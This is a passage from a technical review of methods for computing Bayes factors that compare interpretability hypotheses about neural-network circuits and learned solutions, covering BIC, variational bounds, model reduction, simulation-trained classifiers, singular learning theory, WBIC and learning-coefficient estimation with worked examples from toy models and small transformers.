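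The Laplace approximation requires one optimisation and one matrix with $d^2$ entries, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The matrix has 676 entries for 26 head effects, but about $1.5\times10^{16}$ for the 124 million weights of GPT-2 small. Researchers can simplify the matrix to apply the method to larger models such as probes. A more basic problem is that the approximation fails when the posterior is skewed, has several peaks or is flat in some directions.

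The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) simplifies further by keeping only the best fit, the number of open details and the number of observations $n$:

$$\ln p(D\mid H) \approx \ln p(D\mid\hat\theta,H) - \frac d2\ln n$$

For the 20 prompts this is 0.192 divided by the square root of 20, or 0.043. The formula has no term for the prior, so the result stays at 0.043 when the researcher narrows the prior to rates above 0.5, although the exact marginal likelihood nearly doubles. *Deep Bayes Factors* (2023) explains that BIC corresponds to a particular default, the unit-information prior, which carries as much information as one observation. A researcher who uses BIC has therefore still chosen a prior. For the head whose removal had an effect of 2.5 standard errors over 100 prompts, BIC gives odds of 2.3 to 1 for an effect. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 logit, which was also the scatter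 between single prompts, gives similar odds of 2.2 to 1.

The value of $n$ is also open to dispute. If 500 prompts come from ten templates, the penalty for 26 head effects is 81 nats if $n$ is the number of prompts and 30 nats if it is the number of templates. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) avoids this ambiguity because it subtracts one nat per free parameter whatever the value of $n$, but it doesn't approximate the marginal likelihood.

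Laplace's method and BIC both assume that the data determine every free parameter. This assumption fails for a network's own weights, which can change in many directions without affecting the output, so researchers use other tools for them, such as the widely applicable BIC (WBIC) and the local learning coefficient.

### Variational lower bounds

Variational methods replace the integral with an optimisation. The researcher chooses a family of simple distributions, such as independent normal curves for each open detail, and searches it for the member $q$ that maximises

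$$F = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(D\mid\theta,H)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

The first term rewards fit, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. Friston, Parr and Zeidman (2018), in *Bayesian model reduction*, call the two terms accuracy and complexity. A detail that the data leave unchanged from its prior adds no penalty, whereas BIC charges for it in full. The same quantity can be written as

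$$F = \ln p(D\mid H) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\text{posterior}\big)$$

Since a KL divergence is never negative, $F$ is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. Statisticians call the negative log marginal likelihood the free energy, a name from physics. Neuroimaging papers usually drop the minus sign and use "free energy" for the bound $F$.

The bound is fast to compute and works with many thousands of open details. But a Bayes factor needs the difference between two log marginal likelihoods, and the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low:

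$$\ln B_{12} = (F_1 - F_2) + (\mathrm{KL}_1 - \mathrm{KL}_2)$$

The two KL terms are unknown, because computing them requires the marginal likelihoods. They cancel only if the approximation is equally poor for both hypotheses. Suppose one head compensates for another, so that the data determine their combined effect better than each separate effect, and the two effects have a posterior correlation of −0.9. Approximating this posterior with two independent normal distributions underestimates the log marginal likelihood by 0.83 nats. For a hypothesis with 13 such pairs, the error is 10.8 nats, while for a rival that fixes all its effects it is zero. The Bayes factor is then biased against the first hypothesis by a factor of about 50,000.

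The optimisation can also stop at a poor solution. *Empirical Bayes for Group (DCM) Studies* warns that complex models can have several local optima, and that models with different numbers of free parameters give the search different amounts of freedom. A variational comparison is therefore worth checking against bridge or annealed sampling on a smaller version of the problem.

### Scoring hypotheses that switch parameters off

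Many disputes about circuits concern whether a component matters at all. The hypothesis that a head has no effect is then a special case of the hypothesis that leaves its effect open. The Savage-Dickey ratio computes the Bayes factor for such nested hypotheses from a single fit of the larger one:

$$B_{01} = \frac{p(\theta=0\mid D,H_1)}{\pi(\theta=0\mid H_1)}$$

If zero is more plausible after seeing the data than before, the data support fixing the parameter at zero. The same comparison works for any other fixed value. In the 20-prompt example, the coin-toss hypothesis is the copying claim with the rate fixed at 0.5. At that rate, the prior density is 1 and the posterior density is 0.776. Dividing the first by the second gives a Bayes factor of 1.3 in favor of the copying claim, the same as dividing the two integrals.

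The ratio requires both hypotheses to use the same prior for the details they share. It is also hard to estimate when the data strongly rule out the special value, because few posterior draws land near it. A smooth approximation to the posterior can still give an estimate, but that estimate depends on the approximation's tails.

Bayesian model reduction extends the idea to any change of prior. If $\tilde\pi$ is the prior of the reduced hypothesis $\tilde H$, then

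$$\frac{p(D\mid\tilde H)}{p(D\mid H)} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{posterior under }H}\!\left[\frac{\tilde\pi(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}\right]$$

The researcher fits the full hypothesis once and scores every reduced version from that fit. When the prior and the approximate posterior are both normal, each score takes a few matrix operations. A hypothesis with 26 head effects has 67 million reduced versions, one for each way of switching heads on and off, and a computer could score them all without using the data again.

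The method can also detect a joint effect that testing heads one at a time would miss. Suppose that two heads each have an estimated effect of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.2, a posterior correlation of −0.9 and independent priors with a standard deviation of 1. The Bayes factor is 2.3 to 1 in favour of switching off either head alone, but more than 100,000 to 1 against switching off both. The combined effect is clearly real, but how it divides between the heads is uncertain. Compensation between heads could easily produce this pattern.

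As Friston and colleagues acknowledge, the full hypothesis must contain every parameter of every hypothesis on the list. Copying and suppressing can both be special cases of a model with separate effects on the two names' scores, but there is usually no natural model that contains two unrelated algorithms for addition. Errors in the original fit, including any peaks it missed, also carry over to the hypotheses' scores.

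### The precedent of brain circuits

Neuroscientists developed model reduction and family-level comparison for dynamic causal modelling (DCM), the closest existing parallel to a Bayes factor for circuits. A dynamic causal model uses differential equations to describe how activity in a few brain regions changes, with a free parameter for the strength of each connection. A second set of equations predicts how the activity affects the blood-oxygen signal in a brain scan, and an error model completes the likelihood. Rival hypotheses differ in which connections exist or which ones an experimental condition can alter.

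Penny and colleagues applied this to scans of people listening to ordinary or time-reversed speech. They considered three regions, with six connections that intelligible speech could alter and seven choices of which regions receive the sound directly. This made 64 × 7 = 448 models, and the best one had many close competitors, so they compared families of models that share a feature. They gave each family the same prior probability, divided equally among its members. A family's marginal likelihood is then the average of its members' marginal likelihoods, as with classes of equivalent circuits, but here the members can fit the data to different degrees. *A guide to group effective connectivity analysis, part 2* uses families to reduce 784 candidate models to one result for each of three experimental factors.

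When Penny and colleagues assumed that everyone in the study used the same model, the evidence favored the family in which sound enters only through the posterior temporal region by 25 nats over the next family. When they let different people use different models, the expected share of people using that family was 44%, against 27% for the runner-up, and the probability that it was the most common family was 0.78. Adding up log evidence over prompts can likewise overstate the support for one mechanism when a network uses more than one.

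If such variation is allowed, adding a similar model can split support and change which model ranks first. Penny and colleagues give an example with 17 people, of whom seven favour model 1 and ten favour model 2. If the researcher adds a third model similar to model 2, and four of the ten prefer it, model 1 becomes the most popular. Putting models 2 and 3 in one family restores the ten-to-seven majority over model 1.

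The choice of approximation also affected the conclusions. In an earlier analysis of the speech data, which used the more conservative of AIC and BIC, the ten best models averaged 2.4 connections altered by speech, compared with 4.5 under the variational bound. Penny and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias in AIC and BIC towards overly simple models, because both penalise every connection without accounting for how the connections' strengths depend on one another. The same bias would matter for circuits, where head effects are often correlated. In *Comparing Dynamic Causal Models using AIC, BIC and Free Energy*, Penny (2012) tested the three criteria on simulated data and also favoured the variational bound.

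*Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models* (Rosa, Friston and Penny, 2012) compared model reduction with fitting every model, using 128 models of attention to visual motion in which attention could alter any subset of seven connections. Fitting all the models took about five hours. Model reduction took less than two minutes to fit the full model and seconds to score the rest. The two sets of scores had a correlation of almost 1. On simulated data, both approaches gave the highest score to the model that had produced the data. On a real scan, both ranked the same model first, though its posterior probability was only about 0.16.

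When Rosa and colleagues compared the full model with a much smaller one on data with little noise, separate fits gave larger Bayes factors than model reduction, though both methods favored the same model. Model reduction keeps the noise level estimated for the full model, whereas separate fits estimate it for each model. For circuits, model reduction must therefore use the same error variance for every reduced hypothesis.

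In *Critical comments on dynamic causal modelling* (2012), Gabriele Lohmann and three colleagues challenged the whole approach. They objected that the number of possible models grows too quickly, that the selection procedure is questionable, and that researchers do too little to validate the winning model. As an example of the first problem, a network of four regions allowed about $10^{10}$ models, while published studies had typically compared fewer than 15, according to *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI*. Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan (2013) replied in *Model selection and gobbledygook*, and Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues (2013) answered in *Response to commentaries on our paper* that such a debate was long overdue.

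Supporters of the method have two main defences, the first being that larger searches are practical. *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality* describes comparisons of hundreds of models as commonplace, and *Characterizing Network Search Algorithms Developed for Dynamic Causal Modeling* reports fitting ten sets of 65,536 models. The second defence, which Penny and colleagues make explicitly, is that model comparison was only ever meant to find the most useful model among the candidates, not a true one.

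The first defence answers much of the combinatorial objection, at least for small networks. The second is a large concession, because a researcher who claims that a head copies names usually means that it really does. Validation is easier for artificial networks than for brains studied with scans, because a researcher can intervene on any activation in the network and check whether the winning hypothesis predicts the result.

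Model reduction is still used. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) uses it to score 210 ways of keeping six of a model's ten hidden states, without retraining the model for each one.

### Training a classifier on simulations

All the methods so far need a formula for the likelihood, or at least a program that computes it. Simulation-based comparison only needs a way to generate data under each hypothesis. The researcher picks a hypothesis at random, draws its open details from the parameter prior, simulates a dataset and repeats this many times. A classifier then learns to predict which hypothesis produced each dataset. If both hypotheses are equally common in the training set and the classifier gives $H_1$ a probability of $c(D)$ for the real data, the Bayes factor is

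$$B_{12} = \frac{c(D)}{1-c(D)}$$

For the 20-prompt example, we can simulate 100,000 experiments under each hypothesis. About 4,760 of those simulated under the copying claim, where the rate is evenly spread, will have exactly 14 hits, compared with about 3,700 of those simulated as coin tosses. A good classifier given a count of 14 will therefore assign the copying claim a probability of 56%, which is odds of 1.3 to 1. The simulation automatically averages over the open details, because each experiment under the copying claim uses a different rate.

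*Evidence Networks* (2023) develops training objectives that make it possible to convert the classifier's output directly into a Bayes factor. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) compares the classifier with three alternatives, including a generative network that learns each hypothesis's marginal likelihood from simulations. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) uses estimates from such a network in biology, where the integral is usually too hard to compute.

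Nearly all the computation goes into training the network, before it is applied to the real data. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) points out that the trained network can evaluate any number of datasets quickly, which makes it easy to test on fresh simulations. These tests can show whether the network is well calibrated, meaning that the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models* (2024) ran this check on a comparison of four models of human decision-making.

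If the researcher reduces each dataset to a few summary numbers before training the classifier, the summaries may discard what distinguishes the hypotheses, which *Deep Bayes Factors* notes biases the result. Very large Bayes factors are also hard to estimate. At 25 nats, a million simulated datasets would almost certainly include no counterexample, so the classifier's odds are an extrapolation. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) describes a training objective that overflows numerically for large factors and a transformation that avoids this. It also warns about averaging each hypothesis's log factors against its rivals to combine pairwise comparisons. With three hypotheses, this inflates every difference in log marginal likelihood by a factor of 1.5.

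For circuits, the least demanding option is to simulate the measurements. The researcher draws effect sizes and errors from their priors, then generates a table of results for the same prompts and interventions used in the real experiment. This is useful when the error model is too complicated to integrate, but that model must still be realistic.

The more ambitious option is to simulate whole networks. To compare copying with suppression, a researcher would build or train thousands of networks that complete names by copying and thousands that do it by suppressing the wrong name. Within each group, the networks would have to vary in everything the hypothesis leaves open: the random starting weights, the number of heads that share the work, how strongly the other heads compensate, and what else those heads do. The researcher would then run the same interventions on every network and train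 the classifier on the results. The researcher would no longer have to invent an error model, because the simulations would already include the variation between networks.

This is feasible for small transformers, since researchers have already built or trained some that use known procedures for sorting, counting and copying. It is much harder for language models. Training thousands of copies of GPT-2 small would be expensive, and nobody could label them by mechanism without first answering the question the classifier is meant to answer. Networks built by hand come with labels but may lack the redundancy of naturally trained ones, so a classifier trained on them could give GPT-2 the wrong label with high confidence.

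### Which method suits which problem?

Comparing explanations often leaves between one and a few hundred details unspecified, which standard methods can handle. Comparing learned solutions requires averaging over all the weights of a network, and the general estimators mostly fail at that size. The sizes below are rough, since a likelihood that is slow to compute or a posterior with several peaks can make even a small problem hard.

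| Problem | Open details | Suitable methods | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate or effect of one head | 1 to 3 | Exact formula, grid, draws from the prior | Unrealistic error model |
| Short list of possible circuits | Up to millions of discrete options | Enumeration, grouped into families | The list omits the right circuit |
| Effects of several heads | 3 to 30 | Laplace's method, checked with bridge sampling | Skewed or multi-peaked posterior |
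| Effects with template and setting errors | Tens to hundreds | Annealed or sequential Monte Carlo, thermodynamic integration, nested sampling | Draws get stuck |
| Which of many heads matter | Tens of on/off choices | Savage-Dickey ratio, Bayesian model reduction | A poor fit of the full hypothesis affects every score |
| Large models with separate details for each prompt | Thousands or more | Variational bound | Unknown gaps don't cancel |
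| Mechanisms that can be simulated but have no likelihood formula | Limited mainly by the cost of simulation | Classifier trained on simulations | Simulations don't resemble the real network |
| Solutions in a network's weights | Millions or more | Specialised approximations such as WBIC | Flat directions, and errors of many nats |

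## Can Bayes factors compare solutions in a network's own weight space?

In a comparison of learned solutions, the open details are all the weights of a network. Each solution occupies a region of weight space, made up of the weight settings that implement it. Let $U$ be one such region, $\varphi$ the prior over weights, and $L_n(w)$ the average loss over $n$ training examples, in nats. The likelihood of all the examples is then $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, and the quantity to compute is

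$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

The ratio $Z_n(U)/Z_n(V)$ gives the posterior odds of region $U$ against region $V$, because it includes their prior probabilities, which $\varphi$ determines. Dividing by the prior odds gives the Bayes factor. The log posterior odds and the log Bayes factor therefore differ by the log prior odds, which don't depend on $n$.

### Why Laplace's method and BIC fail

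Laplace's method and BIC both assume that the loss rises in every direction from a single best setting, which isn't true in a network. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, gives the example of a network with one hidden layer, where swapping two hidden units together with their weights leaves the function unchanged. These copies are separate points, so a researcher could count them. Flat directions, along which the weights change but the loss doesn't, cause more trouble. For instance, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output.

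Along a flat direction the curvature of the loss is zero, so Laplace's method gives an infinite volume. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that the second-order approximation no longer contains enough information about the shape of the loss. BIC gives a finite answer, but it applies a penalty of $\frac12\ln n$ for every weight, including weights that make no difference. Statisticians call models with this problem singular.

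A loss with two weights, $u^2v^2$, shows how large the error can be. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses it as a test case because the exact answer is known. The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss is below 0.0001 on 5.6% of the area. For the bowl-shaped loss $u^2+v^2$, that share is 0.008%. Lowering the limit a hundredfold shrinks the area by a factor of 7 for $u^2v^2$ and by a factor of 100 for the bowl.

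The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures this rate of shrinkage. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, then for small $\epsilon$

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\ln\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is often 1. For the bowl, $\lambda$ is 1, half the number of weights. For the cross, $\lambda$ is 1/2 and $m$ is 2, so BIC's penalty is about twice as large as it should be. Doubling $\lambda$ gives an effective number of parameters.

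### The free energy formula

With $n$ training examples, raising the average loss by $1/n$ divides the likelihood by $e$. Only settings within about $1/n$ of the lowest loss therefore contribute much to the integral, and their volume is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$. Multiplying this volume by the best likelihood and taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy. Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, proved a precise version under certain technical conditions:

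$$F_n(U) = -\ln Z_n(U) \approx nL_n(w_U) + \lambda_U\ln n - (m_U-1)\ln\ln n + \text{constant}$$

Here $w_U$ is the best setting in the region. If several settings tie for the lowest loss, the one with the smallest coefficient $\lambda$ dominates. When the loss rises in every direction from $w_U$, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights and the formula reduces to BIC.

The log posterior odds of $U$ against $V$ are the difference between the two free energies:

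$$\ln\frac{Z_n(U)}{Z_n(V)} \approx n\,\big[L_n(w_V)-L_n(w_U)\big] + (\lambda_V-\lambda_U)\ln n + \text{lower-order terms}$$

The loss term grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the complexity term grows only with the logarithm of that number. A simpler solution with a higher loss can therefore have a larger integral than a more complex one when there are few examples, but a smaller integral when there are many.

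The lower-order terms include the prior density near the solution, the curvature in the non-flat directions, the extent of the flat ones, and the number of equivalent copies. These terms can be large. For example, a layer with 512 hidden units has $512!$ orderings, which contribute 2,686 nats. That contribution cancels if both solutions use all the units in distinct ways, but the other terms may not cancel.

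The theory also assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) describes extending the theory beyond that case as an open problem. Successive words in a text are not independent, so for a language model it is safer to treat each document, rather than each word, as one example.

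### WBIC and the sampling estimator

Computing $\lambda$ exactly requires a change of coordinates that is impractical for most networks. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) avoids this by sampling. Thermodynamic integration needs a separate sampling run for each of many powers $\beta$ of the likelihood. WBIC needs only one run, because there is a single power that gives the same answer as the whole integral, and for large $n$ that power is close to $1/\ln n$.

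Ohzeki (2026) gives a short derivation in *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics*. If the likelihood is raised to the power $\beta$, the data count as $\beta n$ examples, so the logarithm of the integral is about $-\beta nL_{\min} - \lambda\ln(\beta n)$, where $L_{\min}$ is the lowest loss. Differentiating with respect to $\beta$ gives the average loss under the weakened posterior:

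$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[nL_n(w)] \approx nL_{\min} + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1/\ln n$ the last term becomes $\lambda\ln n$, which is the penalty in the free energy formula. WBIC is this average:

$$\text{WBIC} = \mathbb{E}_{\beta}[nL_n(w)], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\ln n}$$

For the 14 hits in 20 prompts, WBIC gives a marginal likelihood of 0.055, compared with the exact 0.048 and BIC's 0.043.

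The same average yields an estimate of the coefficient around one trained network with weights $w^*$:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\beta[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

In practice, researchers usually compute the average with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which works as follows:

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Take a small step that combines the downhill direction of the loss on a random batch of examples, a pull back towards $w^*$, and random noise.
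3. Repeat this thousands of times, discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at $w^*$ and multiply by $n\beta$.

If the loss is bowl-shaped around a solution, each weight adds 1/2 to the result. A flat direction adds nothing, because the sampler can move along it without raising the loss.

### Five corners or six

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared solutions in a network small enough that they could check the formula by sampling. The network compresses six input numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct all six. Its output is $\text{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each training example has one non-zero input, between 0 and 1.

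The matrix $W$ assigns each of the six inputs an arrow in a plane. In one solution, which Chen and colleagues call the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network does not represent the sixth input. In another, the 6-gon, the network represents all six inputs, with arrows that point to the corners of a regular hexagon.

The network has 18 parameters, 12 in $W$ and six in $b$. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so the loss depends on only 17 directions near the 6-gon, and the 6-gon's coefficient is 8.5. In the 5-gon, the ignored input's arrow and bias can also vary within limits, which frees three more directions and lowers the coefficient to 7. The losses are 0.04819 for the 6-gon and 0.06874 for the 5-gon. BIC would give both solutions the same penalty, $9\ln n$, so it would always rank the 6-gon first because of its lower loss.

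Chen and colleagues checked the formula by sampling the posterior directly with MCMC, using a standard normal prior on every weight. They generated ten training sets at each sample size, drew 3,000 weight settings for each, and classified the settings by the number of corners the arrows form and the number of positive biases. The most common solution changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples. The classification became unreliable below 400 examples. At 4,000 examples, the chains got stuck near their starting points, so even a good sampler can fail on a network with only 18 parameters.

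The formula predicts that the change happens where the two free energies are equal:

$$-0.02055\,n + 1.5\ln n + \Delta c = 0$$

The first two coefficients are the differences in loss and in learning coefficient, and $\Delta c$ is the difference in the lower-order terms. Setting $\Delta c$ to zero gives $n = 445$. Chen and colleagues add one lower-order term, the prior density at each solution. The 6-gon has larger weights, so its density under the normal prior is lower by 2.75 nats. This moves the prediction to $n = 601$, which agrees well with the samples.

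However, the calculation and the stated likelihood use different conventions. The likelihood is proportional to $e^{-\frac12\|x-f(x)\|^2}$, where $f(x)$ is the network's output, so the loss in nats is half the squared error. The calculation uses the whole squared error, which corresponds to errors with half the variance. Restoring the factor of one half changes the predicted sample size considerably:

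| Loss per example | Leading terms only | With the prior term |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, as in the published calculation | 445 | 601 |
| Half the squared error, as in the stated likelihood | 1,010 | 1,317 |

The second row is correct for the stated model. The published prediction would still be a fair test if the sampling code had also left out the factor of one half, but the description of the sampling refers to the likelihood that includes it.

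The samples suggest that the code kept the factor of one half on the squared error. One run with 1,000 examples contained a few settings of a third kind, the 5⁺-gon, which has five corners and always outputs a small constant for the ignored input. Its coefficient is 8.5, the same as the 6-gon's, and its loss is 0.06180. With the whole squared error and the prior term, the 5⁺-gon should be about 52,000 times less probable than the 6-gon, and 3,000 draws would almost certainly contain none. With half the squared error, it should be 58 times less probable, which would give about 50 draws. This evidence is weak because other lower-order terms and chance differences between training sets also affect the count.

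If the code did keep the half, the formula with its prior term is wrong by a factor of two. For the change to happen at 650 examples, the lower-order terms would have to total −3.0 nats, but the prior term is +2.75. Terms missing from the formula could plausibly account for the difference. Integrating over the three extra directions that matter for the 6-gon contributes $-\frac32\ln 2\pi$, or −2.76 nats, which almost exactly cancels the prior term. Curvature and the extent of the flat directions also contribute, and Chen and colleagues left these out too. They acknowledge that the lower-order terms are poorly understood and can matter.

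The agreement near 600 is therefore weak evidence that the formula is numerically accurate. The evidence is better for its qualitative prediction that the 6-gon replaces the 5-gon as the training set grows. The formula predicts this under either convention and the samples confirm it, but BIC would not have predicted it.

### From ridge regression to memorised tasks

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reasoning to transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs $(x, y)$, where the input $x$ was a list of eight numbers. A hidden list of eight weights, called a task, determined how the output $y$ depended on $x$, apart from some noise. The transformer had to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the pairs before it.

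For each transformer, the researchers drew the tasks from a fixed set of $M$, with $M$ ranging from 1 to 32,768, and they also trained one with an unlimited supply. Two methods of prediction are natural here:

- Ridge regression estimates the task from the pairs seen so far and works for new tasks as well as familiar ones. It is the best method when the supply of tasks is unlimited.
- The memorising predictor compares the pairs with the $M$ training tasks and averages those tasks according to how well they fit. It has the lowest expected loss for any finite $M$, but does worse than ridge regression on new tasks.

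After 150,000 training steps, the transformers with up to 128 tasks behaved approximately like the memorising predictor, and those with 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. The two with 182 and 256 tasks were somewhere in between. In the transformers with 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again as they specialised. It began to rise after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks and 14,700 steps with 128.

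Carroll and colleagues explain this with the two leading terms of the free energy formula. Memorising more tasks should take a more complex solution, so the memorising solution's coefficient should grow with $M$. Its advantage in loss over ridge regression should shrink, because a large set of tasks resembles an unlimited supply. With few tasks, memorising has both the lower loss and the lower coefficient, so training should go straight to it. With an intermediate number, ridge regression is simpler but less accurate, so it should appear first and then be replaced by memorising. With many tasks, the switch to memorising should take longer than the training run.

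Suppose, as a made-up example, that memorising lowers the loss by 0.001 nats per sequence and raises the coefficient by 50. The leading terms then cross at about 670,000 sequences. With a loss advantage of 0.0001 nats, they would cross at about 7.9 million.

The measurements partly support the explanation. The difference in loss between the two ideal predictors shrinks as $M$ grows. The estimated coefficient of the memorising transformers rises with $M$ and overtakes that of the ridge transformers at about the point where the temporary ridge phase begins. But the estimates level off above 32 tasks, whereas they should keep rising if the explanation is right. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these transformers memorise the tasks only partially.

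A coefficient is a property of a set of weights in a particular architecture, so nobody can measure one for an ideal predictor. The estimates instead come from fully trained transformers that behave roughly like the ideal predictors on familiar tasks. No transformer trained on many tasks memorised them, so the coefficient of the memorising solution is unknown in exactly the cases where it must be high for the explanation to hold.

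Most of the sampling chains were also far from convergence by one standard test. Carroll and colleagues discounted this test as too sensitive, because the average loss drifted by less than 2% for 22 of the 25 checkpoints they examined. The worst chains came from the final checkpoints of transformers with few tasks, and the estimates for memorising come from those checkpoints. The sampler used $n\beta = 30$, whereas the theoretical value, $n/\ln n$, is about 8 million for the 153.6 million training sequences. The estimates therefore describe a much wider neighbourhood than the theory does.

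Carroll and colleagues assume that the lower-order terms cancel, although in the toy model those terms moved the crossing point by hundreds of examples. They don't report a Bayes factor, and we can't read one directly from their curves because their loss is a squared error averaged over 16 predictions. With a noise variance of 0.125, the log-likelihood of a whole sequence changes 64 times as much as this loss. The scaling doesn't affect their qualitative argument, but it would change any predicted crossing point.

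### How accurate are the estimates?

Deep linear networks provide the best large-scale test because mathematicians have worked out their exact coefficients. These networks only multiply the input by one matrix after another. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five sampling algorithms on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Every algorithm gave the right answer on average for some step size, but many plain SGLD runs at those step sizes diverged. RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

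The errors depended on how flat the loss was around the solution. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate solutions, those with the lowest coefficients, but was accurate at less degenerate ones. RMSProp-SGLD overestimated the coefficient at the less degenerate solutions. Two solutions with different coefficients will usually differ in degeneracy, so the errors won't cancel in a Bayes factor. If the true coefficient is 1,000 and the training set has a million examples, a 1% error in the coefficient changes the free energy by 138 nats.

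Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that many applications need only the order of the coefficients, or their changes during training. The adaptive samplers preserved the order more often than the other samplers. In a small language model, where no exact values exist, SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates without warning, while RMSProp-SGLD failed visibly when the step size was too large. Existing proofs that SGLD converges rely on assumptions that deep linear networks violate, so its success there has no theoretical explanation yet.

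Researchers also have to tune the sampler to each problem. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments to keep the estimates numerically stable. Researchers have to choose the size of the neighbourhood too. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that a region's coefficient is the smallest coefficient of any point in it, so if the neighbourhood is too wide, the estimate can reflect a different, flatter solution.

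The estimates may not even describe the solution on the full data. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) proves a bound on how far an SGLD chain can shift when researchers remove details of the data that barely affect the model's gradients. When the bound is small, the estimate would be nearly the same on the simplified data. This could help show which patterns a network has learned, but it also means the estimate may not be the coefficient in the free energy formula.

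Exact values for other models would help with calibration. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues developed the first algorithm that computes the coefficient exactly for any polynomial loss with two parameters. They applied it to small networks with shared weights and found that adding layers can lower the coefficient. Any realistic mechanism has far more than two parameters, but the algorithm can still be used to check a sampler for errors.

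WBIC has been tested less on neural networks. Zhou, Ng and Zhang (2026) used it to compare causal graphs in *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding*. They simulated 1,000 observations of five variables and scored the true graph against a version with one connection removed. At a singular setting, where that connection makes no difference to the data, BIC still penalised the true graph for it by 2.9 nats (converted to the free energy scale), while the two WBIC scores were within 1 nat of each other.

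At a regular setting, where BIC and WBIC should nearly agree, all the scores ranked the true graph first but differed on the strength of the evidence. The difference in its favour was 167 nats for BIC on the same scale, 265 for WBIC and 169 for a variational approximation to WBIC. The theoretical error of WBIC grows like $\sqrt{\ln n}$, which is 2.6 for 1,000 observations, so the gap of nearly 100 nats between WBIC and BIC probably comes from the computation. Even in a model with a handful of parameters, ranking the graphs correctly appears much easier than computing an accurate Bayes factor.

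### Training is not Bayesian sampling

Computing $Z_n$ exactly for two solutions would give their posterior odds, but a network trained by gradient descent might not contain the more probable one. In experiments on small image classifiers, trained networks roughly matched Bayesian samples in some settings and differed greatly from them in others.

Chen and colleagues trained the toy model by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting near a solution with four corners. Runs moved from four corners to the 5-gon, and sometimes on to the 5⁺-gon. With each move, the loss fell and the estimated coefficient rose. They never saw a run move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although the 6-gon dominates the posterior at that sample size. The two solutions may be too far apart in weight space, or separated by weights with a high loss.

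Chen and colleagues propose a weaker connection, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. If training moves from one solution to another, the posterior should also shift from the first to the second at some sample size. Their free energy curves are consistent with this for most of the transitions they observed and inconclusive for two. The hypothesis doesn't predict when or whether training will make the move.

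A second discrepancy is that the transformers trained on 362 or more tasks stayed with ridge regression. For any finite number of tasks, memorising eventually has the higher posterior probability, provided that the network can represent it well enough to achieve a lower loss. Carroll and colleagues leave the cause open. They consider several explanations, including too little capacity, too little training, a loss of flexibility late in training, and the possibility that training does not follow the Bayesian pattern. Smaller transformers had slightly lower thresholds, which is some evidence for limited capacity.

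Their explanation also treats training time as if it were sample size. In the formula, $n$ is the number of examples the posterior takes into account, and each counts equally. But in their experiments the learning rate rose steadily over the first 50,000 steps, and every temporary ridge phase in the transformers with 16 to 128 tasks reached its turning point during that period. The learning rate at the turning point for 128 tasks was almost six times the rate at the turning point for 16.

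Ohzeki proposes a version of WBIC for training runs that stop before reaching equilibrium. It replaces the posterior with the distribution of weights that a given algorithm produces in a given time, and replaces $\lambda$ with a coefficient that depends on both the algorithm and the time. This version would be better suited than ordinary WBIC to the question of what a network is likely to learn. But the derivation assumes that a smooth "effective loss" describes the distribution of final weights, and Ohzeki reports no experiments.

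Some transitions run in the opposite direction. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and later switches to a general rule that fits them equally well and has a lower coefficient. Because the losses are equal, the leading terms favour the general rule at every sample size, so they cannot explain why memorising comes first. Carroll and colleagues note that the lower-order terms could explain it within the Bayesian framework. The whole effect would then come from terms they assumed to cancel.

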